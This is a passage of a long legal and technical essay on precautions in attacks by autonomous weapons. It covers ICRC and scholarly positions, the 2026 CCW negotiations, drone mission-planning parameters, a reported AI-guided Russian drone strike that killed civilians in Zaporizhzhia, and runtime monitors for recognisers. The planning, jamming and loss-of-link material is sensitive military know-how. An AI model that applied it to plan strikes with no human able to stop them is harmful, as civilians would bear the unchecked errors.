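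Even within such limits, events after activation may make the user's assessment out of date, particularly in or near cities, so the ICRC also wants a person to be able to stop the weapon. It would require engineers to design the weapon so that the user can monitor and assess the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon without these features would need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which the user launched it.

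The fallback dates back to at least 1907, when states agreed that certain naval contact mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some submunitions from its ban only if, among other things, they have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. But such a device, like a time limit or a boundary, does not protect refugees who arrive twenty minutes after activation. If a weapon has only the fallback, protecting civilians depends almost entirely on another limit the ICRC proposes, which is that users activate these weapons only where there are no civilians.

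It is unclear whether existing law requires a person who can stop the weapon. The ICRC derives this requirement from the duty to cancel, but it also asks states to write it into a new treaty and acknowledges that states disagree about which limits the current rules impose. The duty to cancel does not by itself prohibit AI weapons that lack an abort function, just as it does not prohibit artillery shells, because nobody is required to abort a weapon that cannot be aborted.

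The ICRC has a better argument, based on the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon. In its view, attackers can't excuse the lack of a precaution by pointing to the autonomous weapon that made it impossible, if the precaution would have been feasible with another weapon. If an autonomous weapon works too fast for anyone to intervene, and the commander also has a slower one that would let a person step in and reduce civilian harm, the rules may require the slower weapon. The same reasoning applies if using the autonomous weapon rules out an effective warning to civilians, or if the choice is between two autonomous weapons and a person can quickly deactivate only one of them.

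The ICRC is right to say only "may". A weapon that waits for a person is not a feasible alternative when a missile is thirty seconds from a ship. But the tanks in the valley will be parked there all afternoon, so the commander seems to lose nothing by using a drone whose crew approves each shot.

However, the rule requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, not to maximise human intervention. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, argued in a 2019 speech reported by Jensen that autonomy makes weapons more accurate and precise. If tests showed that a fast autonomous weapon hit the wrong vehicle far less often than a crew did, the rule could favour using that weapon even though nobody could stop it.

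### Verification that stays open after activation

The ICRC's scheme requires the user to finish the legal assessment before activation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the user cannot do this for one of the most basic steps, verifying the target. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks:

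- gathering information;
- judging how reliable it is;
- deciding whether the object is a military objective in law;
- establishing which particular object the weapon is about to hit.

Operators can do much of this in advance, such as establishing that mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives. But they can't establish at noon that the object the sensor will detect at 12.40 is a rocket launcher and not a lorry, which is what Article 57 requires on Sari's reading.

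The evidence for this reading is fairly strong. Attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", and the ICRC's own draft rules of 1958 used much the same words. The US manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is in fact the intended target. International judges have also refused to accept general claims in place of specific ones. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the appeals judges would not infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. All these authorities concern human attackers, so they are clearer about what an attacker must verify than about when a person must finish verifying it.

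If Sari is right, verification is not complete until someone or something has identified the specific object. The proportionality assessment is not complete until then either, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives and so presupposes a verified target. Yet the duty to verify binds those who plan or decide upon the attack, and by 12.40 they have finished deciding. A 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Sari cites, treated how long an assessment remains valid after activation as an open question. Sari answers that the verification part of the assessment was never complete.

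The practical difference between Sari's position and the ICRC's depends on the surroundings. Over open sea, little else flies as fast and as low as an anti-ship missile, so a user who has verified the category has nearly verified each object in it. In a valley with tanks, tractors and lorries, verifying the category gives the user much less assurance about each object.

There are three ways to complete the verification after activation. One is for the drone to find an object, send a picture to a person and wait for approval. This fits the law best, but the user loses most of the benefit of autonomy. The drone needs a working link, which the enemy will try to jam, and it can't strike until a person has looked at the picture. A weapon that needs this approval is arguably no longer autonomous. Sari reports a concern in the UN talks that having a person rubber-stamp a machine's proposals might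 be enough to take a weapon outside any rules on autonomous weapons.

Another way is to let the software complete the assessment. Software could plausibly determine whether an object is a tank, but it is much harder to see how it could judge whether the deaths of four people near the tank would be excessive. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that software learns from precise labels, which can hardly exist for the law's standards because they are vague, perhaps by design. Automating the assessment also conflicts directly with the ICRC's position that humans cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari's division of the work suggests a compromise in which people set the legal criteria beforehand and software confirms the facts. This would work best for targets whose status depends on very few facts.

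The remaining option is to program the weapon to disengage when the facts do not clearly match what its operator approved, for example when it detects people on foot within 200 metres of the tank. Holding fire does not breach the rules on attacks, so the disadvantages are mainly military. The weapon will pass up lawful targets, and an enemy who discovers the rule can protect a tank by parking it beside a bus stop. The safeguard also depends on accurate detection. If a learned recogniser gives a tractor a high score as a tank, nothing will trigger disengagement.

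### The argument that no human judgement is required

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejects the ICRC's premise altogether. In Jensen's view, the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who, or what, must carry it out. If a weapon could perform the analysis at least as well as a person, Article 57 would not prohibit it from doing so. Jensen argues that the legal standard should be the best possible application of the law, rather than the best humans can manage. Ney argued similarly in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians, but that the treaties do not treat it as an end in itself.

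One objection is that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a weapon is not such a person. Jensen answers that the phrase was always meant to reach well beyond the person who fires the weapon, and that it covers the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so someone can still be held accountable.

Jensen supports this with a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it properly. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the guidance system steers it. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis, and attacks like this are routine.

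Ekelhof's scenario shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target, but it does not follow that nobody has to judge it. Although the pilot did not verify the target, someone else verified the particular target the bomb was going to hit. Nobody has done this for the object that the drone will find at 12.40.

Jensen and the ICRC both generally want autonomous weapons to be able to break off an attack, but they disagree about whether a person must be able to make them do so. Jensen argues that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon itself, and that states should test this ability when they review a new weapon. Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch, cannot be called back, and so holds autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than artillery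 shells. The ICRC would accept a self-destruct mechanism where a person cannot intervene.

The wording of the duty favours requiring a person who can stop the weapon. An attack must stop when it "becomes apparent" that it is unlawful, which implies that someone has noticed. If Sassòli and Quintin are right that the attacker must be fully aware of the unlawfulness, then an attack that no human is watching will almost never trigger the duty, however badly it goes. Jensen could reply that engineers can build the triggers into the weapon, but those triggers would cover only situations that someone had foreseen, and the duty exists largely to deal with unforeseen ones.

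Jensen accepted in 2020 that the technology of the time could not exercise human-like judgement. AI has improved greatly since then, so the question of what the law would allow a capable machine to do is now less hypothetical. A state would still have to show that the particular weapon it wants to field breaks off attacks when it should, and it could not show this with good results from other AI systems.

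Existing law probably has no general rule that every autonomous weapon must have a person who can stop it. But under the choice-of-weapon argument, a commander who uses a weapon without such a person needs a good reason. The commander can easily find one when defending a ship from missiles on the open sea, but much less easily when using the weapon in a valley with a road through it.

### What states agreed in September 2026

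Jensen also relied on the lack of agreement between states, and there was little agreement in 2019. Greece and Germany thought the law required some degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom thought direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable, and that control came from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life. States did adopt eleven guiding principles that year. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, under these principles humans cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to machines. This makes humans responsible for an attack but does not settle whether anyone must be able to stop it.

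Agreement has grown, at least on paper. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework for weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to it.

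The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, describing the text to the committee preparing the next conference. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. It specifies how people exercise both and sets out measures to that end. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

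Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement. Neither account mentions a requirement that users be able to deactivate the weapon. A lawyer who wants to argue that the text requires an abort function needs its exact wording, which is in the final report that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The drafts put the measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36.

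ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the July draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to any of them, and that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text by insisting on changes. Negotiators also removed references to design and development, which matters for stopping an attack because engineers have to build in an off switch at that stage.

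The ICRC had also asked states to restore a limit to targets that are military by nature. The limit had appeared in a December 2025 draft and was gone by July.

Some states also put narrow readings on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared hours before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised in advance. The following week, Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important but that states should decide its form and methods for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.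 A post published by the Lieber Institute concludes that the final report does little more than restate existing law.

The text is not binding, but it weakens Jensen's argument. It is harder to maintain that states see no need for human involvement when 128 of them have agreed that control and human judgement are necessary. However, "control" is a vague term. It could mean a supervisor who watches a live picture and can abort the attack, or a commander who sets the boundaries beforehand and then stops monitoring. Türkiye's reading allows for the second meaning.

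### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on the morning of the 21st after overnight talks. The main question was whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported doing so by September, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiations.

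More than 100 states wanted a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or could accept one, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to obstruct stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

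Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought these weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. China had asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and the United Kingdom had asked for one that preserved the September consensus. Neither called for a binding treaty in its statement there.

The conference agreed on a two-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group may develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,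 called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee the month before.

The mandate creates no new restrictions, so anyone who activates an autonomous weapon still has to apply Article 57 and its customary counterpart. Even if the expert group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, a single state could block it. Russia has told the other parties that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, but states have gone outside the convention before. In 1997, a year after the parties tightened the convention's rules on mines, states that considered those rules too weak agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join it.

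## Planning an attack that can still be stopped

A supervisor can stop an autonomous weapon only if the people who planned the attack left a way to do it. Before activation, they have to decide which weapon to use, what types of target it may attack, where and for how long it may operate, how many strikes it may make, what conditions require the attack to stop, who may order a stop, and what the weapon does if it loses contact. If they loosen one of these limits, they usually have to tighten another.

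Suppose a battalion wants to destroy ten enemy tanks in a valley. A farm road through the valley carries about twenty civilian vehicles an hour. The battalion's armed drones can recognise tanks and fire without further approval, and their radio link works most of the time.

### The weapon and its targets

The stricter choice of weapon may just be a different mode of the same weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If the battalion uses its drones this way, a person looks at every target before a strike, but each strike needs a working link and an operator's attention. Full autonomy makes more sense if the battalion has to hit all ten tanks at once or expects heavy jamming.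 Even then, a commander needs a good reason to pass over a weapon that people could stop.

An order to the drones could specify ten particular tanks or any armoured vehicle in the valley. The narrower order can fail quickly. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before it arrives. If the drones may then hunt for single tanks, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved. Without that permission, the attack fails even though the tanks are still lawful targets and no civilian is near them.

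How narrow the order should be depends partly on whether the battalion's staff or the weapon can better tell the tanks from everything else. Sari describes target selection as narrowing a large pool of candidates in stages, and points out that a headquarters can process far more information than a weapon carries on board. The staff should therefore narrow the pool as much as they can beforehand, for example by excluding the farmyard where tractors park. A narrow target profile also reduces wrong matches, but it causes the weapon to miss tanks under camouflage nets.

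### Area and duration

A large area lets the drones find tanks that have moved, and a long duration lets them wait for tanks to come out of hiding. Both also expose more civilians to the drones' mistakes. A simple formula shows how fast this risk grows.

Suppose a weapon observes N civilian vehicles and wrongly matches each one to its target profile with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong match is (1 − p)^N, which is close to exp(−Np) when p is small. The chance of at least one wrong match is therefore about 1 − exp(−Np). If p is 0.5%, that chance is about 4.9% for ten vehicles and 18.1% for forty.

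On the valley road, ten vehicles pass in half an hour and forty in two hours, so extending the search from half an hour to two hours raises the chance of a wrong match from about one in twenty to almost one in five. Enlarging the search area can have the same effect. If civilian vehicles are spread evenly across the countryside, doubling the radius of a circular search area quadruples the number inside it, again from ten to forty.

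A planner can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the chance of a wrong match below 1%, the drone can observe at most two civilian vehicles, which takes about six minutes on this road. The 0.5% error rate is also hard to establish. If testers show a recogniser 600 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is no higher than 0.5%, but only for similar vehicles in similar conditions.

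Assuming that errors are independent understates the worst cases. Suppose the recogniser makes no mistakes in ordinary weather, but on one day in fifty, dust makes it mistake a quarter of civilian vehicles for tanks. Its average error rate is still 0.5%. Averaged over many two-hour missions, the chance of at least one wrong match falls from 18% to 2%, but on the dusty day the drone wrongly matches about ten of the forty vehicles. With independent errors, it would almost never wrongly match more than two. Sending several drones with the same software doesn't help, because the dust would affect them all in the same way.

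The formula also leaves out civilians standing next to a real tank. A wrong match may not kill anyone, since a supervisor may veto the strike or the missile may miss. The formula is best used for comparing plans, and a commander shouldn't read 4.9% as the actual risk to people on the road.

A weapon can also keep to a time limit more reliably than to a limit on area. A drone needs only a clock to keep to a time limit. To stay inside an area, it has to determine its position, and an enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals that most drones navigate by. If planners rely on a boundary to protect the village at the end of the valley, the drone needs either a second means of navigation or an instruction to break off the attack when it can't determine its position reliably.

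### Strikes, stop conditions and authority

The dusty day example is the main argument for a low limit on the number of strikes. If a drone must wait after its first strike until a person has checked the result, an error that would have hit ten vehicles hits only one. The disadvantage is that, if the targets really are tanks, the other nine start moving as soon as the first explodes. One compromise is to check the first strike and then allow the rest in small batches. Single-use loitering munitions can each strike only once, but a swarm of thirty can still make thirty strikes.

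A stop condition is an observable event, fixed before launch, on which the attack must be paused or ended. "Stop if the harm becomes excessive" does not qualify, because no sensor can observe excessiveness and a supervisor would have to make the whole legal judgement on the spot. "Stop if three or more people are on foot within 200 metres of the target" does. For the valley, the planners might add these:

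- The drone has matched more than ten tanks, although reconnaissance counted only ten.
- Traffic on the road is well above twenty vehicles an hour.
- The drone's estimate of its own position is off by more than 100 metres.

The condition about the eleventh tank is easy to apply and does not require understanding how the recogniser works. If the recogniser identifies an eleventh tank, either it or the reconnaissance is wrong, so the plan rests on a mistake.

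Strict conditions for continuing the attack do little harm here, because the tanks will probably still be there in an hour. Looser conditions are easier to justify on a ship under missile attack, where a needless stop could kill the crew. Strict conditions also produce more false alarms, and operators who have seen twenty of them may pay less attention to the next. The drone's sensors will never pick up some of the most important information, such as a telephone call from a village clinic or news that the tank crews have surrendered, so operators need a communications link to the drone to stop the attack on those grounds.

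Someone must also have the authority to stop the attack. In the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the people who received the warning could not stop the firing themselves. The battalion could let anyone who is watching the attack or who receives such a warning order a pause, but let only the commander order the drones to resume. The argument for giving fewer people this authority is that an enemy may try to fake a stop order, and each additional channel gives the enemy another way to try. Passwords and encryption are a better defense against fake orders than preventing an officer who knows that the target is a clinic from ordering a pause.

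### If the weapon loses contact

When the link fails, the drone does whatever its makers or users set it to do. Each of the four common options is dangerous in some situations.

| Behaviour | Reason to choose it | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming does not defeat the attack | The strike goes ahead on old information and nobody can stop it |
| Loiter | The link may come back | The drone may go on searching for targets, or run out of fuel over a village |
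| Return | People near the target are safe and the force keeps the drone | An armed drone flies over towns and friendly troops, perhaps without reliable navigation |
| Self-destruct | The attack ends and the enemy captures little | Debris and explosive fall on whoever is below, and the mechanism may fail |

What a drone does when it loses its link to the supervisor should depend first on why the commander considered the attack lawful. If the plan relied on a supervisor watching the road, losing the link removes part of the justification, and the drone should at least hold its fire. If the commander had assumed that nobody would be watching, as with a missile fired at a radar on an uninhabited island, losing contact affects the justification much less.

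What the drone continues to do after losing its link also matters. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on if the signal failed. In both cases, people had chosen the targets. A drone that goes on looking for new ones is far more dangerous. The 2012 edition of the US directive on autonomy in weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves after losing communications.

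In the valley, the planners could combine several behaviours. When the link fails, the drone locks its weapon and circles over a bare hillside for three minutes. If the link is still down, it flies home by a route that avoids the village. If it lacks the fuel for that, it comes down in a disused quarry. Somebody has to check each of these places on a map and make sure the drone can find them without satellite navigation.

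An enemy who learns about these settings can use a jammer to send every drone home. This is the strongest military argument for letting a drone continue, and it has some force. But a commander who accepts it gives up the ability to react to anything on the road, and should make up for this by limiting the attack to a smaller area and a shorter time.

States dealt with a similar problem at sea. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines drifted into shipping lanes and stayed there after the fighting ended. China's delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed some 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The convention that followed required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them no longer controlled them, anchored mines as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed their targets.

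The useful idea in these rules is that the weapon becomes harmless by default, without anyone sending it a command. The one-hour limit does not suit faster weapons well. A mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could be 100 kilometres away. The rules also did not protect a fishing boat that hit a drifting mine within the hour, or an anchored mine still at its mooring. For anchored mines, the warring states only had to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping, do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, and, if they stopped watching them, announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permitted.

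### Engagement limits in US policy

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to modern weapons. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will stay within the directive's limits on time and area. A weapon that can't stay within them must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Without a communications link it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

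The same rule covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which makes it more useful than a limit on time and area alone. For example, a commander can set the constraint that no people are on foot within 200 metres, and a weapon that detects a pedestrian there would have to break off the attack or seek human input. This protects people only if the weapon can detect pedestrians reliably and the commander thought to include the constraint.

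The directive also requires an interface that gives operators transparent feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. It incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, under which it must be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. These rules do not require every weapon to have a link throughout its flight. The directive is internal policy, which the department can change on its own, and it does not apply to mines.

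Commanders cannot use an approved weapon wherever they like. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review.

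The 2023 edition of the directive may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 3 September deadline seems to have passed without a public announcement of a new edition. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide, but the Pentagon may have replaced it quietly, as it did its targeting doctrine in April. That doctrine, according to NDTV, suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it is separate from the directive and doesn't replace it. Anyone planning or judging a US attack after the summer of 2026 should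 first check which edition applied.

### The Harpy's abort

Some weapons can break off an attack without an outside order. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from around 1990, flies over an area and searches for enemy radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches its target profile, it dives at the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy can abort the dive, climb and resume its search.

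The Harpy's built-in way of breaking off an attack is unrelated to the reasons for which the law requires suspension. If the crew of an air-defence radar on an empty hill switch it off, the Harpy breaks off, even though the radar is still a military objective and nobody else is in danger. If the radar is transmitting from a street where families are queuing for water, the Harpy completes its dive, because the signal is the same as it was on the hill and its sensor, which measures radio emissions, can't detect the people.

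The Harpy's abort serves a military purpose, because the munition survives to attack again and the enemy has to keep the radar off. It may also spare civilians if the radar's crew happen to switch the radar off in time, but a planner who counts the abort as a precaution for civilians is relying on the enemy to trigger it. Reliable protection for civilians has to come from where and when the commander sends the Harpy, and from good evidence that civilian radars in the area don't resemble the target.

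For any automatic abort, including those in newer weapons, planners can ask what the sensor measures and whether that measurement would change if a civilian arrived. A drone that breaks off when its confidence score for a match drops would avoid attacking many doubtful objects, but it would still fire at a correctly recognised tank beside a school.

### Advance control directives

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed in 2023 that commanders should record such decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in medicine. Patients use an advance care directive to state, while they are still able to decide, which treatments they want if they later cannot. A commander would likewise decide in advance, with time and legal advice, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

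This would require the battalion's staff to write down all eight choices, including those that people tend to leave at the factory setting, such as what the drone does when its link fails. The document would also help an investigator see what the commander foresaw and accepted. If it allowed two hours on a road with twenty vehicles an hour, the commander could hardly claim later to have been surprised by civilian traffic.

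The medical comparison is weaker as a justification for the attack itself, because the people on the farm road, unlike a patient, have not agreed to the risk. A doctor at the bedside can also see when a patient's instructions did not anticipate the situation, and can ask the family or a court. A drone without a link can only apply the instructions it has, so a written plan cannot fulfil the duty to cancel. The ICRC expects users to account in advance for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and an advance control directive would help them do so. For changes that nobody foresaw, the directive should name a person who can still step in, or explain why the attack is acceptable without one. It should also have an expiry time, so that nobody reuses it when more civilians may be present, such as on market day.

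### Jamming and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

Each of these precautions is easier with a link to the operator, but the war in Ukraine gives both armies strong reasons to do without one. If an enemy jams the radio signal, the pilot of an ordinary drone loses the video feed and control of the drone, often just before it reaches its target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, an investigation for The New York Times, also reports that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that finds its own target needs no pilot within reach of the enemy.

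Jamming also affects satellite navigation. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had disrupted satellite guidance so effectively. A drone that already carries a camera and a computer for navigation needs little extra hardware to recognise targets.

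Some designs resist jamming and keep a person involved. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag or break. A drone could also carry a receiver that accepts only an encrypted abort command. The receiver would not reveal the drone's position, because it would not transmit, but a strong jammer could still drown out the command. It would be most useful where the jamming is patchy.

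The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had none of this, according to the Ukrainian officials and experts whom Kramer interviewed. On 6 July, one flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. People had programmed it to fly to that station and then choose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

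Investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the US chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could see terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, the drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting.

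These findings support one another, but they are not equally strong. A missing antenna shows that nobody could steer the drone by radio, but that is also true of a drone that flies to fixed coordinates. The code is much better evidence that software chose the final target, but the public depends on officials of a country at war with Russia for that evidence. The Times photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. As Meduza notes, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, an expert at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

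If the account is right, nobody could have cancelled the attack once the drone was in the air. Its camera sent no picture to anyone, so its footage could not have made the danger to Bubynets apparent to the people who had launched the drone. An observer in the city could have phoned them a warning, but they would have had no way to send the drone a new command. The legal assessment therefore centres on the decision to launch.

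That decision looks very hard to defend. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, unless, for example, it fuels army vehicles. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026), citing CNN, describes a systematic campaign of roughly three such strikes a day. Recognition errors do not explain that many strikes. People chose the stations, and on this evidence the software was searching for the targets they had set.

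A low rate of wrong matches would not have saved the three people who died, either. The drone seems to have hit the wall because it navigated badly, and an explosion beside a petrol station is deadly whether or not the drone has recognised the right tank. Other drones of this type failed to explode and landed largely intact, which left live explosives in a city. The 1907 rule that torpedoes must become harmless once they miss would have been a sensible requirement both for the drone that hit the wall and for those that failed to explode.

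Some experts argue that weapons with AI are safer than artillery shells and unguided bombs because they can detect what they are about to hit. That is a fair point about weapons that can detect people and break off an attack. If a drone detects only propane tanks, its camera makes it more accurate but won't make it stop when people are present.

Russia launched the drones in waves. Its commanders could not recall a drone in flight, but they could have held back the next wave once they learned what the last one had hit. A force that uses weapons without a communications link can act on new information only between launches, so it should plan gaps long enough for someone to find out where the previous drones came down.

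## Detecting unexpected behaviour during an attack

A stop condition protects people only if a supervisor or an onboard program detects in time that it has been met. This doesn't require understanding how the recogniser works. A supervisor who can't explain why the software labelled something a tank can still check whether the drone is inside its area, whether the picture is clear and whether a second sensor gives the same result.

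Engineers can automate many of these checks with a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or movements during use and raises an alarm or takes over. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives a definition that fits most monitors. The monitor converts the data recorded so far into a score and raises an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so *ReAP* (2026), another robotics paper, rates monitors jointly on detection, false alarms and how early the alarm comes.

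A monitor's false-alarm rate needs to cover the whole attack, not just a single check. If a monitor checks once a second and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a two-minute search has a 70% chance of at least one, assuming the checks are independent. Successive video frames look much alike, so the checks would not be fully independent and the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

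### What to watch

For the drones hunting tanks in the valley, the main options are these:

| What to watch | Example of an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | The drone is 300 metres outside its area | A bus inside the area |
| The tracked object | Its label flips between "tank" and "lorry" | A tractor with the label "tank" in every frame |
| Input quality | Dust has halved the contrast of the picture | A clear picture of something unfamiliar |
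| Reported confidence | The score for "tank" drops below 90% | Errors with a high score |
| A second sensor or model | The radar return is too weak for a tank | Errors that both make |
| The scene around the target | Four people are walking within 200 metres | People indoors or under trees |

Position and time are the easiest things to monitor well, because the rules for them are short and need no machine learning. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) describes monitors on NASA research drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The engineers had a mathematical proof that the monitor's code matched its specification, and tests showing that it would not crash or run out of time or memory. Such a proof doesn't show that the specification covers every danger, or that the GPS reading is accurate.

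The system needs a separate monitor to check for people near the target, because the other monitors will not raise an alert when it correctly recognises a tank beside a queue of people. The detector used to find people is usually also a learned model and makes errors too.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A recogniser computes a raw score f_c for each class c that it knows, and usually converts these scores into confidences that add up to one:

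p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the classifier's highest confidence is low. It can miss a picture that doesn't match any class strongly, because the confidences depend only on the differences between the raw scores. For example, if the classes are tank, lorry and tractor, raw scores of 10, 4 and 3 give 99.7% for "tank", and so do the lower scores of 4, −2 and −3.

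The energy score, for which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula, keeps this information:

E = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T)

With T set to its usual value of 1, the two pictures have energies of about −10 and −4. The higher energy suggests that the second picture is less familiar.

A distance score uses the network's features, the long list of numbers into which it converts each picture. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate the average features μ_c for each class. They also estimate a matrix Σ that describes how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together. For a new object with features z, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class and keeps the smallest:

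d² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A deviation therefore counts for more in a feature that is normally steady than in one that varies anyway.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared these scores on object detectors for road scenes and for everyday photographs. They set each score to accept 95% of familiar objects and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Their own method, PLUM, changes a distance score in two ways. It uses features from before the layers that serve only the known classes, and it compares each object only with familiar objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the picture.

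| Score | Unfamiliar objects missed, road scenes | Unfamiliar objects missed, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 79–81% | 72–75% |
| Energy | 56–60% | 57–60% |
| Standard distance | 57–59% | 97–98% |
| PLUM | 14–24% | 29–44% |

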